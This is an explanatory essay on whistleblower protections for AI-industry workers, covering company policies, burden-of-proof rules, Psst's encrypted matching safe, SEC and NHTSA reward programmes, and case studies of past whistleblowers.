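In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies, the internal rules on who may report what, to whom and with what protection. AIWI's *AI Companies* lists Psst and Inman's firm among more than 30 supporters. Without the policies, employees and outsiders cannot judge whether an internal channel is safe. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing them, because the policies describe procedures and contain no trade secrets. One AI employee said in AIWI's survey that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. AIWI also wants companies to publish results, such as the number of reports and retaliation complaints they receive. The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

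Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce those already signed. In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. Employees can report anonymously, but their reports go to the executive responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed the company's promise of internal and external reviews but noted that it had not published its rules on other misconduct. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies.

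OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, before the campaign began, and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. The new version (OpenAI, 2026) covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers or society, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It therefore appears to cover the researcher whose company did poor tests but broke no law. Under it, employees may also report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. Leaks to the media still count as misconduct.

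The policy's weakness is that OpenAI wrote it and can change it. In a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that the new version wholly or partly met eight of its 13 recommendations. But AIWI warned that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they expressly say so, and that American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss people at will. OpenAI's policy contains no such binding language and offers no appeal to an employee who disagrees with the outcome. If OpenAI fired the researcher for raising a danger that broke no law, and she had raised it only internally, she might be unable to enforce the company's promise.

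## What a protected channel would need

A right not to be fired for reporting a concern helps an employee only if she can prove why the company fired her. In KQED's *The Whistleblower Playbook*, a 2024 interview about two California prison officers who reported misconduct, Inman said that employers in every industry she has worked with respond to whistleblowers by drawing attention away from the problem and towards the person who raised it. Former managers also often tell a whistleblower's prospective employers that she is disloyal.

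Inman called the odds of winning a retaliation claim in the United States "very dire", because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal. Her example was a worker whose lateness everyone tolerated for years until the worker spoke up. She would like American laws to make the employer prove it had a legitimate reason, as the EU's Whistleblower Directive does.

### Who has to prove the reason for a dismissal

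Suppose the researcher who warned about biological weapons is often late for work. Six weeks after her report, which the law protects, the company fires her, citing her lateness. Nobody had complained about it before, but no email connects the firing to the report, and her manager denies any connection. A judge finds it equally likely that the company fired her for the report or for being late.

Under the traditional American rule, the researcher must prove that the company fired her because of the report. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses. Under the Directive, she must prove only that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation unless the company proves otherwise, so the company loses on the same evidence. If the company could show that it had fired several other people for similar lateness, it would probably win under either rule.

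Inman's proposal is sensible because the employer holds most of the evidence, including managers' messages and records of how it treated other employees who arrived late. Wilson and colleagues recommend a similar rule for AI workers.

Some American laws already provide part of this protection. Under Sarbanes-Oxley and California's section 1102.5, an employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway. Devin Kim therefore does not have to show that his safety warnings were xAI's only reason for firing him. Inman's complaint applies less to AI workers in California than to American whistleblowers in general.

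A different burden of proof would do little about bad references, since a rejected applicant rarely learns what a former manager said on the phone. It also wouldn't make cases quick. Wilson and colleagues report that the Labor Department spent nearly four years investigating a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett. His case was still unresolved three years later, when he died. They want whistleblowers to be able to move a case to federal court if the department hasn't decided it within 180 days. Inman is also concerned about what whistleblowers go through in the meantime. In 2024 she and her law partner Poppy Alexander were working with federal legislators on a bill to provide them with mental health support.

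### How Psst's safe works

In the same interview, Inman said that solidarity among whistleblowers was one of the strongest ways to encourage reporting, and that she wanted more ways to bring them together. Psst's digital "safe", which opened the following January, is an attempt to do that.

Psst's founders want to solve what TIME calls the first-mover problem. Several employees may have the same concern, and each might speak up if the others did, but they may never find out about each other because nobody wants to risk a career by going first. Mark MacGann, who leaked Uber's internal documents and sits on Psst's board, waited many months for colleagues to step forward, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Psst borrowed its approach from Callisto, a project that lets students who report sexual assaults find out whether someone else has named the same attacker.

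Psst describes a process with four steps:

1. *Deposit.* Using a personal device, the employee writes an account of the concern, which the safe encrypts. The employee can tag it with the organisation, the department and the type of concern.
2. *Choice.* The employee can ask for a lawyer immediately, wait until someone else deposits a similar concern, or keep the account as a private, dated record.
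3. *Match.* Psst's legal team compares the tags by hand. If two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts them to check.
4. *Contact.* The lawyer speaks to each depositor separately about the legal options. Nobody learns who the other depositors are or what they wrote.

Each person then decides whether to go further, alone or with the others, and whether to stay anonymous. They may take the information to a journalist, a member of Congress or a regulator. Anyone who chooses to be contacted must confirm that they are seeking legal advice, which is free, so that lawyer-client confidentiality covers what they deposit.

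### Three employees with one piece each

Three employees of a hypothetical AI company do not know each other. A tester has seen a new model give useful help with a biological weapon. An engineer knows that managers cut the remaining tests from six weeks to four days. A finance employee has seen a draft letter to investors from which an executive deleted a sentence saying the tests were unfinished.

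Each of them can think of an innocent explanation. The tester may assume that somebody fixed the problem, the engineer may assume that the early results were good, and the finance employee may assume that the tests had since finished. But together, their accounts suggest that the company released a dangerous model and misled investors about it.

Combining the accounts could also reveal a violation of law that the tester's warning alone might not. With the finance employee's information, the three may have a securities violation to report to the SEC. Federal law would then protect them, and they might receive a reward.

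Information scattered among several employees may never come out. Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder, said in CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025) that three people at Meta each knew part of a story about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Each was working with a different journalist or civil society group, and the story never appeared. Wilson and colleagues make the same point about Boeing, where employees who had each noticed safety hazards did not know about one another.

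### What the safe cannot do

Most depositors may never get a match. In its first year Psst received about 100 requests for support, 55 of them through the safe, and Gibson could point to at least one match. Those 55 people could have come from any technology company or government agency, so few were likely to share an employer, let alone a concern. Most people wanted to talk to a lawyer right away, and so far Psst has been more useful for free legal advice than for helping insiders find each other. Gibson says more people need to know about the matching service, and she hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year.

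Even when two employees have related information, their reports can go unmatched if they label them differently. *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes tools the lab designed for a future version of the safe. In that design, reports match only if they are tagged with the same company and type of issue. If the tester chose "AI safety" and the finance employee chose "fraud", the system would keep both reports sealed. A lawyer comparing tags by hand might notice that both reports came from the same company.

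The new design does address a different risk. TIME pointed out that a Psst lawyer has access to the key that decrypts deposits, so an opponent could sue to get it. In the lab's version, the employee's device would encrypt each report, and several independent servers would each hold a fragment. They would release the fragments only once enough matching reports had arrived, with Psst setting the threshold. The lab also found ways to confirm that someone works at a company without learning their name. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Trapp describes one in which employees email themselves a randomly generated grocery list from a work account, and a signature that the company's mail server adds proves where the message came from. In 2026, Psst was still recruiting an engineer to build the next version.

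Anonymity is weakest in small teams. If only five people saw a test result, a news story about it leaves the company with five suspects, however well Psst encrypted the report. Companies can also search for leakers. According to AIWI, OpenAI built a tool that used internal messages and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information. Gibson responds that a group is harder to punish. When former Microsoft employees disclosed the company's work for oil producers, Microsoft could not immediately tell which of them had supplied the information. Disclosing as a group doesn't help, though, if each fact points to a different person.

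A deposit also doesn't give anyone legal protection against retaliation. SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act protect reports to certain officials and people inside the company, not deposits in a nonprofit's safe. A private record could later help an employee show what she believed and when, but it would not show that her employer knew. Anonymity can weaken a legal claim, because a company that does not know who made a report can plausibly deny punishing that person for it. Alexander said that people who report to the SEC often face an uncomfortable choice about whether to tell their employer, since telling them gives some protection.

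Gibson accepts that people who use the safe may still face retaliation, but argues that relying on a few individuals to wreck their careers is worse. That is a good reason to offer the safe, but better laws are still needed, and Psst's own lawyers also support them.

Inman has long said that workers outside the United States can use American whistleblower programmes, and the safe may be particularly useful to them. AIWI's *Psst.org* lists Psst's support as open to technology workers anywhere. A worker abroad could use the safe to find out whether an American programme covers their case. But Psst offered its service only in English in its first year, and its lawyers are qualified in California, New York and Washington, DC, according to AIWI's *Psst*. A worker who loses a job in another country will usually have to rely on a local lawyer and whatever protection local law provides.

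### What rewards pay for

Rewards are the core of Inman's legal practice. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects because of their information, if the penalties exceed $1 million. If the company in the example paid $40 million for misleading investors, the three employees could share between $4 million and $12 million. They would get nothing if it paid $900,000, or if the model was dangerous but lawful.

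Large awards are also rare. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. Many of those awards were for tips from earlier years, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

New AI laws would not automatically produce large rewards. SB 53 offers none, and it limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a single fine would not exceed the SEC's threshold. Even without a threshold, 30 per cent of a $1 million fine would be $300,000, far less than the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose when he left OpenAI.

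### Inman's proposal for aviation

Inman has argued for a whistleblower reward programme in aviation, another industry where mistakes can kill people. Inman and Kosak (2022), in *Air travel could be much safer with an aviation whistleblower program*, asked Congress to create one at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Ashley Kosak had spoken up about working conditions at SpaceX. They proposed a whistleblower office, an online portal, anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and substantial rewards for people who report violations of aviation law.

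Their model came from the car industry. Mark Lillie warned his employer, the airbag maker Takata, about a volatile explosive in its airbags and resigned in 2001 after executives ignored him. With no government programme to turn to, he eventually took his story to the New York Times, which published it in 2014. Faulty Takata airbags have killed more than two dozen people. In 2015 Congress created a whistleblower programme for the car industry at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), with rewards of 10 to 30 per cent.

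Gwang Ho Kim, a quality control engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, reported engine problems through NHTSA's whistleblower programme. NHTSA imposed $81 million in penalties and in 2021 paid him about $24 million, close to the maximum share. His case also illustrates Inman's point that a foreign worker can use an American programme.

Inman and Kosak thought the law that already protected airline employees from retaliation did not go far enough. The law offers no rewards, as Whistleblower Network News' *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections* notes.

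Inman does not appear to have made an equivalent proposal for AI. Much of the aviation plan would transfer easily. An AI agency could have a whistleblower office, an online portal and anonymous reporting even if it never fined anyone. The rewards would be harder to transfer, because the FAA and NHTSA enforce detailed safety rules and can penalise companies that break them. Congress would first have to write such rules for AI and choose an agency to enforce them.

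### What past whistleblowers did

Two collections of cases give some idea of which parts of a channel matter most. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample of 30 people from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to record details such as each person's motives, whom they told and what happened to them.

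At least 17 of the 30 suffered retaliation, and at least 13 suffered harm to their careers. Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 13, and at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their report. At least 26 had moral motives, while eight were motivated partly by money. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation and half outside it, but at least 25 eventually reported it outside.

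Only four of the whistleblowers in the sample sought anonymity, but this is weak evidence of what most whistleblowers want, because famous cases are more likely to involve people whose names are known. The sample is also small and leaves out people who never spoke up, who may well have been more afraid than those who did. GIJN reports that the vast majority of Psst's new clients wish to remain anonymous.

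Beri and Baker conclude that an AI whistleblower office should offer rewards, anonymity and protection from retaliation, and have enough staff to handle tips. It should also advise people who are not sure whether they have seen a violation. That advice would be especially useful in AI, where an employee may not know whether a worrying test result breaks any rule. Only four people in the sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so the cases provide little evidence of how well rewards work, and Beri and Baker rely more on experiments and economic theory for that.

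AIWI's case studies are closer to the AI industry. Four of the six named whistleblowers raised their concerns internally before going outside their organizations. One was Shane Jones, who warned Microsoft that its image generator produced violent and harmful pictures, then told regulators and the public. He still works at Microsoft. AIWI says that another of the six won in court but cannot find work.

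AIWI also studied 16 anonymous disclosures about AI companies between March 2025 and February 2026, all made through journalists. Reports that managers or regulators handled quietly would not appear in this collection, so journalists may not be the usual first choice. Still, some AI employees are going to journalists, the route with the least legal protection. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side of any of these cases.

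### Paid informants and internal reporting

Some people object to paying whistleblowers on principle. Sir David Green, then head of Britain's Serious Fraud Office, said in 2018 that "moral responsibility alone should motivate witnesses", according to Mondaq's *Talk Is No Longer Cheap*. Nick Ephgrave, who later held the same post, disagreed. He pointed out that whistleblowers prompted only 5 per cent of the office's investigations but led to 86 per cent of one American agency's penalties in 2022, according to RUSI's *Rewarding whistleblowers can't be done without wider reform*. He credited American rewards for the difference. But the two figures measure different things, and the countries also differ in their laws and in how much money their agencies recover.

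Rewards might also attract false accusations. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm as long as the agency rarely acts on them. Their argument is stronger for fraud than for AI safety, because judging a disputed warning about a model takes technical experts, whom a new office might struggle to hire. Beri and Baker cite complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year.

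Another fear is that payment will weaken people's moral reasons for speaking up. Beri and Baker found conflicting experimental evidence on this, though a review of experiments suggests that, overall, rewards make people more likely to report. They recommend paying AI whistleblowers a larger share than the SEC does, because AI employees may be giving up very lucrative careers.

The most practical objection is that employees will take a problem to the government for money when a manager could have fixed it sooner. Alexander says that people always try to get the problem fixed before they call her firm. This is encouraging, since many of her clients could expect a reward. But people who hire a whistleblower lawyer have usually failed to get a response inside the company, so their experience doesn't show how many others would go to the government first.

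The SEC has tried to reduce the incentive to skip internal reporting. An employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days keeps the earlier date for reward purposes, so a colleague cannot gain priority by going straight to the government after them. But the Dodd-Frank ban on retaliation still encourages employees to skip internal reporting, because it protects them only after they have reported to the SEC. An AI reward programme could avoid that mistake by protecting employees from the moment they tell a manager.
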